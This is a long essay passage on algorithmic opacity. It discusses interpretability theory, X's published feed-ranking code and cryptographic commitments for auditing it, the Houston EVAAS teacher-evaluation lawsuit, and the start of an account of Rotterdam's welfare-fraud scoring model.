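Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that whether simple formulas are more readable than neural networks, as many people assume, depends on what "readable" means. He offers three possible meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

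By these standards, the filter with 2,000 words has understandable parts but is too large for anyone to take in as a whole. But classifying one message takes only 150 additions, which a person could do in half an hour. Lipton draws the same distinction for decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions, but sorting any one case takes only ten of them. He concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a huge linear formula can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

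*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, arranges Lipton's three properties as levels, so a model that a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The loan formula from the first section is a counterexample. The applicant could do the whole sum by hand, but one of its four inputs was a bureau score that nobody at the bank could explain. Lipton's decomposability requires understandable inputs, so the formula was simulatable but not decomposable. Creel's view that a model can have one form of transparency without the others fits this case better than the survey's levels do.

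Lipton also warns against trusting weights that seem easy to read. In a model of flu risk, he notes, the weight for vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 vaccinated people are old and 100 are young, and the numbers are reversed among 1,000 unvaccinated people. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, from 20 to 10 per cent among the old and from 4 to 2 per cent among the young. Yet there are 92 cases among the vaccinated and 56 among the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. The weight for vaccination would therefore be positive in a model without age and negative in a model with it. Both weights are easy to read, but the first could lead a reader to the harmful conclusion that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

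A readable weight can still be a useful warning. Lipton recounts a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. Someone reading the model could notice the odd weight, but would have to ask the doctors to learn the reason for it.

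Creel objects to Lipton's first property. She argues that following one input through to its output is not enough to make a model transparent, since the easiest path might end immediately in an error message. She wants knowledge of how the parts relate, which would let a person predict the system's behaviour on untried inputs. She concedes that Lipton may have meant every path, as his wording allows both readings. The choice matters in practice because a person with a refusal letter mostly needs to follow her own path, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs to follow all of them.

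### One problem or several

Burrell presents the mismatch as one form of opacity, but her two examples differ. Each part of the spam filter makes sense, but there are too many of them. In the digit network, even a single hidden unit, with its 400 weights, doesn't match any concept people have. Cutting the spam filter's word list to five words solves the first problem. A similar reduction would not solve the second, which calls for new ways of describing what a unit responds to.

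Philosophers have since classified opacity in other ways, several of which Doboszewski and Elder (2026) list in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Florian Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it learns, and Anders Søgaard distinguishes the reasons for a given output from the reasons for the weights. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) questions whether one theory can cover everything that people call the black-box problem, and criticizes the literature for rarely specifying when opacity is a problem and for whom.

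The opacity that comes from a model's size is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it, though there is no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability as the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the true result. The builder of a readable model decides how much of this opacity it will have. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models wherever the stakes are high.

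Whether the rest is permanent is more contested. Paul Humphreys, whose work on computer simulations started much of this debate, defines opacity relative to a person and a time. In his stronger definition, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), a process is essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and calls any system based on neural networks opaque in principle as well as in practice. This is too strong as a generalization, since the perceptron that computes "and" is a neural network with two weights. Stein and Raidl argue more carefully that some opacity may be irreducible, because sensitivity to starting weights and training data is fundamental to how networks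 learn, and removing it would change the learning itself. But their argument concerns how a network got its weights, and a person could understand the finished network without knowing that.

Some methods already reduce the opacity of finished networks. In 2015 researchers at Google started with an image of random noise and altered it step by step until their network classified it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, apparently because the network had learned from photographs of people lifting weights. Nobody had guessed this from its correct classifications. Creel counts the discovery as run transparency because it revealed something about the training images. It seems to be at least as much a discovery about the learned rule, and her categories do not separate the two cleanly. Burrell's pictures of hidden units came from the same family of methods and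 revealed very little, so the opacity she found in 2016 was partly due to the limits of her method. Researchers now apply much stronger methods to language models.

Other methods explain one decision at a time without examining the network's internals. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, tests a model on inputs similar to the original and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. A doctor might get the list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" to explain a diagnosis of flu. As Creel notes, the original model never builds such a list, although the list does describe how the model behaves for similar patients. For the spam message with 150 small weights, a list of four words would account for 0.12 of the 2.7 points that counted against it. The treasurer could read that list, but deleting all four words would not get her message through.

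People can also trust a classifier without understanding it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on opaque machine learning to produce images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results. They worry more about the simulations of hot plasma behind some of this work, which are also opaque. A spam filter easily meets their requirement for independent checks because its users can look through the spam folder for mistakes, but a lender has no similar way to see which applicants it was wrong to refuse.

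## X's ranking code: published source and the system that runs

Burrell ran her spam filter herself, so she knew that the code she had read was the code that sorted the mail. X, which changed its name from Twitter in 2023, picks and orders the posts in each user's "For You" feed on its own servers, so users cannot check whether the code it publishes is the code it runs. The company first published its ranking code in March 2023, and in January 2026 it published the code of a rewritten system, which it has since updated.

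### One post on its way to a feed

The two systems work differently inside, but a post goes through much the same steps in both. Suppose Ana posts that her town's swing bridge will close for repairs. Tom, who lives nearby but does not follow her, opens the app that evening.

The software starts by fetching candidate posts. In 2023 people posted roughly 500 million tweets a day, according to the company's announcement as quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*. Twitter narrowed these down to about 1,500 for each feed, half of them on average from accounts the user followed. Ana's post can reach Tom's list because people he follows have liked it. The 2026 system draws on the same two sources. In its repository, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, a component named Thunder handles followed accounts and one named Phoenix searches everything else.

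A model then predicts how likely Tom is to react to each candidate in ways such as liking, replying to or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results. Twitter's files call these fixed numbers weights, but "multipliers" is less confusing because employees choose them, whereas the weights inside the model are set by training.

In this invented example, a like has a multiplier of 1, a reply 20 and a report −200. Ana's post competes with a photo of a cat.

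| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Cat | 25% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.27 |

The bridge post ranks first, although Tom is much more likely to like the cat post. If an employee halves the reply multiplier to 10, the bridge post's score drops to 0.10, below the cat post's 0.25. The order also changes if the multipliers stay the same but the model puts Tom's chance of replying to Ana at 1.8 per cent instead of 2, which lowers her score to 0.26. Explaining why the bridge post ranks first therefore requires both the multipliers and the trained model.

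Filters remove posts that Tom should not see, such as those from people he has blocked, and other rules limit how many posts by one author appear together. The software then adds items that were not ranked by score. Mehmet Aras found in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the 2026 code inserts advertisements, prompts and suggestions of accounts to follow. If the app's request names a post for special delivery, the code puts it at the top.

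### What the company published

In 2023 Twitter said it would not release the model's trained weights or its training data, to protect users' safety and privacy. Its repository, *the algorithm*, had build instructions for most components but no top-level file for assembling them. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, adds that key parameters and sets of features were also missing or appeared only in abstract form.

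*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent analysis, found that the main code gives every multiplier a default of zero, which would make the weighted sum zero for every post. The working values were also public, but in a second repository. There a like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75.

Even these numbers are uncertain. NYU CSMaP's analysis says a reply is worth 27 retweets, but the values of 13.5 for a reply and 1 for a retweet make it worth half that. The two readings may come from different versions of the file. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the company had already updated the file once since the release. The Institute points out that platforms change such numbers often, so a published table remains useful only if the company keeps it current.

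Elon Musk, who owns X, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the release to 20 January. X updated the repository on 15 May, and Björn Roberg reports in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that he could not compile the new version into a running program because parts of it were missing. The code referred to more than sixty named settings, including the multipliers for likes and reports, but the file with their values was not included. Aras also found that sixteen files used a missing module of helper functions.

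A much larger release followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026) describes it in a Russian security news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, as the production code with working multipliers, and reports that copying a post's link counts forty times as much as a like. The release also revealed bonuses for new authors and rules to prevent a monotonous feed. X still withheld the systems that use Grok, its sister company's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the platform's rules. The company said that spammers could use these systems to get around those rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

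| Release | What readers got | What X or Twitter left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for most components, and a separate file of multipliers | Trained weights, training data, top-level build files |
| January 2026, as updated in May | Code for fetching, scoring and filtering posts | Values of the multipliers, shared modules, the prompts for judging posts |
| August 2026 | Code for ranking and filtering, with multipliers and model settings | Systems that use Grok to predict rule violations |

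X told ETV Bharat and other outlets that outside researchers had trained and run its scoring model before the release (*X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker*, 2026). If so, the published training code works. But a model that researchers train themselves may score Ana's post differently from X's model, just as the pharmacy and the school in the spam example used the same training code and got different filters.

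A smaller part of the August release may be more useful to Ana than the code. X began testing a page called "Under the hood", where selected users can see which labels the company has put on their accounts and posts in the past month. The page can show her whether her bridge post has a label that limits its reach. She still cannot see how Grok judged the post, because X keeps those systems private.

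### Fewer features to read

The 2023 model was a neural network with many inputs, or features, designed by engineers. *Reference & Glossary*, a companion to the independent analysis, counts about 6,000 features in the main ranking model and about twenty in a simpler model that narrowed down the candidates first. One feature might estimate how often a user interacts with a given author. A reader who found it in the code knew that the model could take this into account.

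X's engineers wrote in the January 2026 repository that they had removed every hand-designed feature and most of the manual rules. They replaced these with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and adapted its code from Grok-1. The transformer takes a sequence of Tom's recent actions, such as likes and replies, together with a candidate post, and predicts what he will do next. Training determines which patterns in that history matter. This makes the code tidier, but a reader can no longer search it for the word "author" to learn how Tom's past dealings with Ana count.

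The loss is limited because the older list of features showed only what went into the 2023 network. Without the trained weights, outsiders could not tell whether a feature raised a score, lowered it or hardly affected it. Even with the weights, a reader would have had the same difficulty interpreting them that Burrell found with her digit network.

Some of the code remained readable. In the May code, Aras found a step that guesses a user's gender and assigns the guess a confidence value. Another component gives posts a quality score and a "slop score", and rates replies from 0 to 3. He could see that the code produced these values, but not how the live system used them all. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also questions whether publishing part of the code brings clarity, since Grok's role in setting priorities is unclear. The January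 code revealed less than the 2023 code about why one post ranks above another. X filled part of that gap in August, mainly by publishing numbers.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

All of this assumes that the servers run the published code. Introna questioned that assumption in *Maintaining the reversibility of foldings* (2007). A compiler turns the programmer's source code into machine instructions, which depend on libraries and an operating system that other people wrote and other compilers translated. Which instructions execute depends on the data and settings at that moment. An inspector sees only the source code, so Introna concludes that it is "virtually impossible to know if the code you inspected is the code being ...".

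In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a program's source code may not reveal what the running program does. He described a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it compiles a login program. The compiler also detects its own source code and adds both behaviors to each new version of itself. The programmer can then delete every trace from the source, and someone who reads the login program and the compiler line by line will find nothing wrong.

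Within hours of the 2023 release, readers found code that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and then deleted the labels. Readers could check that the published code did nothing else with them, but could not check what ran on the servers. The live system can also change without new code, because large platforms let engineers adjust settings such as the multipliers while the software is running.

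Introna's phrase "virtually impossible" overstates the difficulty of checking software that people install themselves. Some projects arrange their code so that everyone who compiles it gets an identical file, which users can compare with the one on their computers. The comparison is harder for X because it requires complete source code, which the May release did not provide, and access to the company's machines.

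On 15 July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it is what the company runs. Christine Hall (2026), in *Elon to Open Source X's Codebase. Believe It When Git Happens*, points out that he did not name a licence. Social Media Today's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* doubts that he will follow through and claims that he did not keep his January promise, which is too harsh, since X did publish code that month, though ten days after the promise instead of seven. A more lasting problem is that reviewers can vouch only for the system running when they visit, and an engineer may change a multiplier the next day.

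### Proving that a rule produced a result

Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues (2017) proposed a way around this in *Accountable Algorithms*. They argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They want an organization to show that it fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, a property they call procedural regularity. The organization can do this while keeping the rule secret.

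The method starts with a hash, the type of calculation winnowing uses to turn letters into numbers. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. On Monday, X could put its multipliers and trained model into one file, add a long random number so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the file's contents, and publish the hash. Kroll and his co-authors call this a commitment. If X later raises the reply multiplier from 20 to 21 and gives an auditor the altered file, the hash the auditor computes will not match Monday's.

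The commitment fixes the rule but does not show that X used it, so X also commits to the data behind Tom's feed and, after ranking the posts, produces a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check this proof against the two commitments and the feed Tom received. In one common design, a program writes out the whole calculation in a redundant form, so that a single false step causes errors almost everywhere, and the checker tests a few places at random. If X has moved Ana's post down by hand, the check will almost certainly fail. If the check succeeds, the checker knows that the committed rule and data produce this feed, without having seen the multipliers or Tom's reading history.

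This is a good answer to Introna, because the checker does not have to trust the layers of translation in X's system. If a dishonest compiler altered the ranking, the result would no longer follow from the committed rule, and X could not produce a valid proof. The checker must still trust her own checking program, but it is comparatively short, and several people can write it independently.

The obstacle has been that proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it. In *zkGPT*, Wenjie Qu and colleagues (2025) cut the time to prove one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. In *zkPyTorch*, Tiancheng Xie and colleagues (2025) needed about 150 seconds on a single processor core for each token, or word fragment, that a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights produced. In 2023 Twitter assembled a feed in under 1.5 seconds on average, about five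 billion times a day. If each feed took 25 seconds to prove, proving all of them would keep about 1.4 million machines running around the clock.

But X would not have to prove every feed. Hashing takes little compute, so X could commit to every feed and let an outside body choose afterwards which ones to check. One feed in a million would be 5,000 proofs a day, which two machines could handle at the same speed. A real feed would take longer because it involves hundreds of candidates, and X would have to adapt its model to the whole-number arithmetic that these proofs generally use. Even so, checking a sample looks affordable for a large company. The sample would catch a change that affected many users, but probably not one aimed only at Ana.

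A valid proof does not make the rule fair, as Kroll and his co-authors accept. X could commit to a rule that subtracts half a point from every post by a local newspaper, apply it to everyone and pass every check. A designer can prove a particular property, such as that the rule never uses a person's sex, but somebody must first decide which properties matter and state them precisely. The proof also does not help anyone understand the model. It confirms only that the arithmetic is right, as working through the digit network's multiplications by hand would.

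### What outsiders learned from the feed itself

Researchers can also compare what the ranking shows people with what they would have seen without it. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, just before Twitter's first code release, they had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, including what emotions it expressed and whether they wanted to see it.

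Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but did not prefer the ranked political tweets. None of the published multipliers is for anger. One plausible explanation is that angry tweets attract replies, to which Twitter gave a high multiplier, but the experiment compared whole feeds, so it cannot identify which component was responsible. The participants were volunteers from an online research panel, so the percentages may not hold for all users.

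In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested how the feed affects its users. In 2023, after the first code release, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party allegiance did not measurably change.

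Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after the ranking was turned off, so those activists' posts also appeared in the chronological feed. By then, part of the ranking's effect was in users' lists of followed accounts, which no release of X's code would include.

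## Houston's teacher scores: a result nobody outside could recompute

Houston's teachers had no second score to compare with their own, whereas researchers could study X's ranking from outside by comparing it with a second feed. Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston Independent School District, the city's main public school authority, rated teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS. A private company, SAS, owned the software, calculated the scores and sent them to the district. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012), in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*, call it the most widely used system of its kind in the United States.

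The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and seven teachers sued the district on 30 April 2014, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Teachers sue Houston ISD over evaluation practices*. Nine teachers were plaintiffs by the time a federal judge ruled three years later. The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), describes what the district told its teachers, what it withheld from them and what it did not know itself.

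### From a class's marks to a rating

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher added to her pupils' test results, given how those pupils had done before. The version below simplifies EVAAS and uses invented numbers.

A model first predicts each pupil's result this year from earlier results. A pupil with an expected result of 70 who gets 64 has a gap of −6. The average gap across the class is a first estimate of the teacher's effect. In a small class this average is unreliable, because one pupil who sits the test with a fever can move it a long way. Value-added models therefore commonly pull the average towards zero, and pull harder when the class is small. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

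Value-added score = average gap × n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of pupils, and k is the variance of pupils' gaps within a class divided by the variance of teachers' true effects. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If pupils' results are noisy and teachers differ little, k is large and the score shrinks a lot. With variances of 60 and 4, k is 15.

Houston rated teachers on an index, which was the score divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to have thrown the score off, and in the simplified model it is the square root of 60 / (n + 15). The table compares two teachers whose pupils fall 4 points short on average.

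| | Class of 10 | Class of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | −4 | −4 |
| n / (n + 15) | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Value-added score | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Standard error | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Index | −1.03 | −2.04 |
| Houston's rating | Below | Well below |

The district used the index to assign one of five ratings. An index under −2 meant "well below", and one from −2 up to −1 meant "below". An index of at least −1 but less than 1 meant "no detectable difference" from average growth. The two upper ratings began at 1 and 2.

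The teacher with 25 pupils is just past the lowest cut-off. If a clerk entered one pupil's result 3 points too low, correcting it would raise her average gap to −3.88, her index to −1.98 and her rating to "below". Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99 on the real index, although the two fall in different categories.

### What a low score could lead to

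Student performance counted for half of a teacher's overall appraisal until 2014 and for 30 per cent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district added low value-added results to its reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their value-added scores. The school board tracked progress towards this goal, and the district also judged principals by it.

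Far fewer teachers left than the goal implied. According to the court, 20 to 25 per cent of those rated ineffective left in each of three school years, and these figures do not show how many left because of their scores. However, the district confirmed that four teachers had learned by letter that the board had accepted the superintendent's recommendation to dismiss them for a lack of student progress "as reflected by value-added scores". The union's president, Zeph Capo, identified twelve members who had lost permanent contracts over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to another post without a termination hearing.

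The district argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore the score. The judge found this hard to believe, because the board itself used the score to decide who was ineffective. The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors match their classroom ratings to the value-added scores. The district denied it, and the judge thought the evidence left the question open. If the allegation was true, a teacher could not have used a good classroom report as independent evidence against a bad score.

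### Why her own pupils' marks were not enough

Teachers received an overview of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of their pupils showing how much of each pupil's teaching the district credited to them. They had limited access to pupils' test histories and did not get the equations, the code, or the marks of the other pupils in the comparison.

The district did not have the code either. It admitted that it had never checked the scores SAS sent or hired anyone to do so. Like the bank that bought its applicant's bureau score, the district relied on another company's number, which it could not explain.

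Rothstein had far greater access to the underlying code than any teacher, but he still could not reproduce the scores. The court's opinion does not give the size of the discrepancy or record a proven mistake in any particular teacher's score, so his failure shows only that even an expert with partial access could not determine whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. A witness for the district said of teachers who tried to calculate their own scores, "You can try, but you're not going to come up with the same answers."

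Part of the difficulty would remain even if SAS published everything about its method. In the simplified formula, a teacher can work out the average of her pupils' marks, but the expected results and k come from other teachers' pupils. Suppose a district has 100 classes of 25 and uses the average growth of all 2,500 pupils as the expected growth. One teacher's pupils fall 3.8 points short of it, which gives her an index of −1.94 and a rating of "below". The district then discovers that it recorded every mark in a colleague's class 20 points too low. Correcting them raises the overall average by 0.2 points. The first teacher's pupils are now 4 points short, so her index is −2.04 and her rating is "well below", although nothing about her own class has changed.

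The district had told its teachers much the same thing in a list of frequently asked questions. It said that it could not correct one teacher's information without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that a new run might change everyone else's report. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". That may exaggerate the size of the effect, since EVAAS compared pupils with a statewide average, which one class barely affects. But a small shift can change the rating of a teacher near a cut-off, and she would need everyone's data to know whether it had.

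### The ruling and the settlement

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and a teacher's contractual right to keep her job counts as property. Earlier court decisions required a school district to give a teacher its reasons for dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error in them. The Houston teachers said they could not show errors in a score they could not check.

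The court agreed, relying on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and questioned its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. The Houston judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because scientists accept drug tests but still argue about value-added scores. The secrecy was also harder to excuse than the missing samples, because SAS could presumably have run its program again.

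The district replied that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge accepted this, but concluded that while SAS could keep its secrets, the district would have to stop basing dismissals on them.

The teachers' victory was narrow. The judge refused to end the due process claim without a trial, but he did not decide the case or order anyone to disclose anything. He counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measures good teaching. They argued that the scores were unstable and biased against certain kinds of classes, and so had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers. The law requires very little of a government on this point, and Rothstein had conceded that there was good evidence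 that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The experts disagreed about the method. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, names two well-known researchers, Tom Kane and John Friedman, who testified for the district.

On this reasoning, a district may use a crude measure of teaching as long as teachers can check the arithmetic. The reasoning also applies only to public bodies, so the woman whose bank refused her a loan could not have used it.

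The two sides settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to set up a panel that includes teachers to discuss appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS. Capo said the settlement ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The wording would still allow the district to use such scores again if it found a contractor that would meet the standard.

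### The case for secrecy and a reply

A company that has spent years developing a scoring system may reasonably worry that if it publishes the system, a competitor could copy it and charge less. If that happened often, fewer companies would invest in such systems. Organizations that use scores also worry about gaming, or raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) think that organizations use both arguments too freely. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests and knows more about the work. Cofone and Strandburg regard anyone who makes decisions affecting people's rights as acting partly for the public. Secrecy may protect an investment, but it can also hide careless work, and outsiders cannot tell which it is doing.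 Their article does not mention Houston, but the case is a good test of their proposals.

They accept trade secrecy only where a developer needs it to recover its costs. When a government orders a custom-made system, the price already covers those costs. They concede that secrecy can be justified for off-the-shelf products, which makes EVAAS a harder case for them because SAS sold it widely. Their argument that a market rewards good work only if customers can recognize it fits Houston better, because Houston paid for scores without ever checking one.

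Cofone and Strandburg set four conditions for disclosure to lead to gaming. The measure must be loose enough to manipulate, the disclosure must concern something people can change, changing it must be worthwhile, and the change must raise the score without any real improvement. Publishing the EVAAS equations would probably not meet the second condition, because a teacher cannot change her pupils' past results or the marks of children in other schools. She could drill her class for the test and neglect everything else, but she could do that without seeing the equations.

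They would first require organizations to publish an error profile, which shows how often a system errs in each direction and for each group of people. These figures are of little use to competitors or people hoping to cheat the system. In one of their examples, a system with an overall error rate of 10 per cent is right for 97 per cent of one group but only 65 per cent of another. The organization would have to justify such a difference. If it could not, a court or regulator could demand more information in stages.

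An error profile for Houston would have been hard to compile, because nobody has a list of the teachers who are truly effective. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or, if that is impossible, publishing the results for each group. Education Week (2017) reports that teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving students were among those at risk of lower scores. The district could have published the share of "well below" ratings among these teachers and among the rest. It would have had to explain any difference, though a difference would not have proved bias. A thorough review would probably have relied on classroom observation, which would be useless as a check if supervisors had adjusted their ratings to match the scores.

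A teacher cannot learn from error rates whether her own score is wrong. For cases that need more detail, Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different information to different audiences. The public might get error rates and a description of the data, while an auditor, a government agency or a union's expert examines the code under a duty of confidentiality. This would meet most of SAS's concerns about competitors. Rothstein's experience suggests that the expert must also receive everything the calculation needs, a condition Cofone and Strandburg do not spell out. They warn that such intermediaries have their own interests, so it matters who pays them.

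They also argue that people overstate technical opacity. Developers choose how complicated to make a model, and a simpler one often performs nearly as well. Even when nobody can follow a model's calculations, its developer can disclose its training data and objective. The Houston case supports this argument. The main obstacle there was secrecy, Burrell's first form of opacity, rather than a mismatch between the model and human reasoning. The district described the software as having "many layers of calculations", but an expert does not have to find each layer intuitive to rerun the program and compare the results.

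### What a teacher needed to contest her score

An explanation of the kind that European law requires for some automated decisions might have told a teacher which results counted against her, but she would still have had to trust SAS's arithmetic. To show an error, she needed someone on her side to be able to recompute her score from the same data. SAS could have used the proofs that Kroll and his co-authors recommend to show, without exposing its program, that it applied one fixed rule to one fixed set of marks. But such a proof would succeed even if a clerk had typed one of those marks wrongly, so her expert would have needed the marks as well. Most of them belong to other teachers' pupils, which is a further reason to give them to an expert under a duty of confidentiality and not to every teacher who asks.

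Even a teacher who found an error would have struggled to get it corrected. The district said it would not promptly recalculate an individual teacher's score, and SAS had no say over anyone's job. A hearing officer could in theory have set the score aside, but only by going against the board's own definition of an ineffective teacher. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, argue that to contest a decision, people need a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation. They describe other researchers' distinction between recourse, where a person learns what to change to get a better result, and appeal, where she argues that the result was wrong. Advice on how to raise next year's score is recourse, and it does not help a teacher whose score this year rests on a wrong mark.

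Texas law gave teachers facing dismissal a formal process in which they could bring a representative, question witnesses, present evidence and address the board. None of this could reveal a mistake in a calculation that no witness could reproduce. Going to court instead took three and a half years and the support of a union with more than 6,100 members. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of one's legal rights among the barriers to appealing in court. By the time the district agreed to the settlement, the twelve members on Capo's list had been out of their old posts for about three years or longer.

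## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model: an audit with full access

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a scoring model to choose which welfare recipients to check for payments they were not entitled to. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with the magazine WIRED and published the results in March 2023. Unlike the expert in Houston, who had partial access to the software and could not reproduce the teachers' scores, the reporters obtained a working file of the model and could calculate a score for anyone, including people they made up.

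About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. The model, which the city built with the consultancy Accenture, gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and called in people from the top of the list, about 1,000 a year on average. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, some of these people only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes who reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Officials, not the model, then decided whether to cut or stop a benefit.

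Braun and colleagues say Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment of a planned successor, gives 2018 as the starting year. The city developed the last version in 2020 and finished the resulting checks in 2021.

### How the reporters got the model

Getting the material took nearly two years. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city first released the code that trained the model, a list of the inputs, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. As with Burrell's spam filter, the training code did not contain the trained model.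 The city handed over the trained model in autumn 2022, after long negotiations and with a court case in prospect.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of charts showing the distribution of each input's values. The reporters found the real rows of data behind the charts in the page's source code. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the rows. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, and the reporters decided to keep them until after publication.

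The rows also lacked the training labels, which recorded whether an earlier investigation had found fraud. Braun and colleagues do not state the number of past cases, but they calculate that 6.93 per cent of them would be about 880 people, which implies roughly 12,700 cases.

### Five hundred small corrections

The model is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Training starts by giving every past case the same score. It then builds a tree that sorts the cases into groups with yes-or-no questions, and slightly corrects each group's score if it was too low or too high. Each new tree does the same with the errors that remain. Rotterdam's model has 315 inputs and 500 trees, each with up to nine questions.

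Two invented trees are enough to show how this works. Everyone starts at 0, and each tree adds one number from this table.

| Tree and first question | Has children | No children |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, under 35 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Tree 1, 35 or over | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Tree 2, moved house in the past year | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Tree 2, did not move | +0.05 | 0 |

A formula then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1: score = 1 / (1 + e^−total). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. A 28-year-old woman who has a child and has not moved has a total of 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, which gives a score of 0.587.

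| Person | Score with a child | Score without a child |
|---|---|---|
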